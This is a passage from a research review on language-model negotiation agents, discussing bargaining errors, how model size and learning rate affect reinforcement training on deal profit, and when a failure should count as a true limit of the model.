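### What would count as a limit of the models

Conceding too quickly and overspending look mostly like habits, since training largely removed them from the 30-billion-parameter buyer. Other errors don't look like agreeableness. In AgoraBench, a GPT-4o-mini buyer bid $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480. It seems to have lost track of its own position, since an overly agreeable buyer would have kept raising its bid. Oh and colleagues saw this problem especially in smaller models.

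Model size may therefore set a limit, though training can hide where that limit is. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which trains a model on the profit from its deals, concludes that such training improves results more than using a larger model does. Tabacof and Joglekar tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, and the small models at first seemed unable to learn. With the same training settings, the gain was 0.001 for the 2.3-billion-parameter model, 0.023 at 4.5 billion, 0.063 at 12 billion and 0.078 at 31 billion. But when they tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the gain at 4.5 billion rose to 0.089, the largest of all.

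Even with the higher rate, the smallest model scored 0.460, below the 12-billion-parameter model's 0.525 before any bargaining training. This suggests that size still matters, although the two smaller models also have a different internal design and the researchers trained each version only once.

Finding good trades between terms seems harder to teach than holding out for a better price. In Tabacof and Joglekar's two larger models, at least three-quarters of the sellers' gain came from terms such as price, on which the two sides want opposite things. With the original learning rate, the buyers lost almost as much as the sellers gained. A seller trained on its own score still has a reason to look for good trades, because they leave more for it to claim. These sellers may have been unable to find such trades, or opening with a long list of demands may have been easier to learn. The 12-billion-parameter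 seller named specific terms in 2.4% of its opening messages before training and 76.6% after training at the higher learning rate.

Researchers should call such a failure a limit of the model only if it persists after well-designed training, against several kinds of counterpart, and when the model has the information it needs. A simple program with the same information should also succeed. If it doesn't, the task itself may be the problem.

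Claude Opus 4.7's failure to profit from correct probabilities in TERMS-Bench comes close to meeting these conditions. But the program used as the ideal player was also given the counterpart's rules, and Opus had not practiced against that counterpart. Opus might learn those rules from a few thousand practice games.
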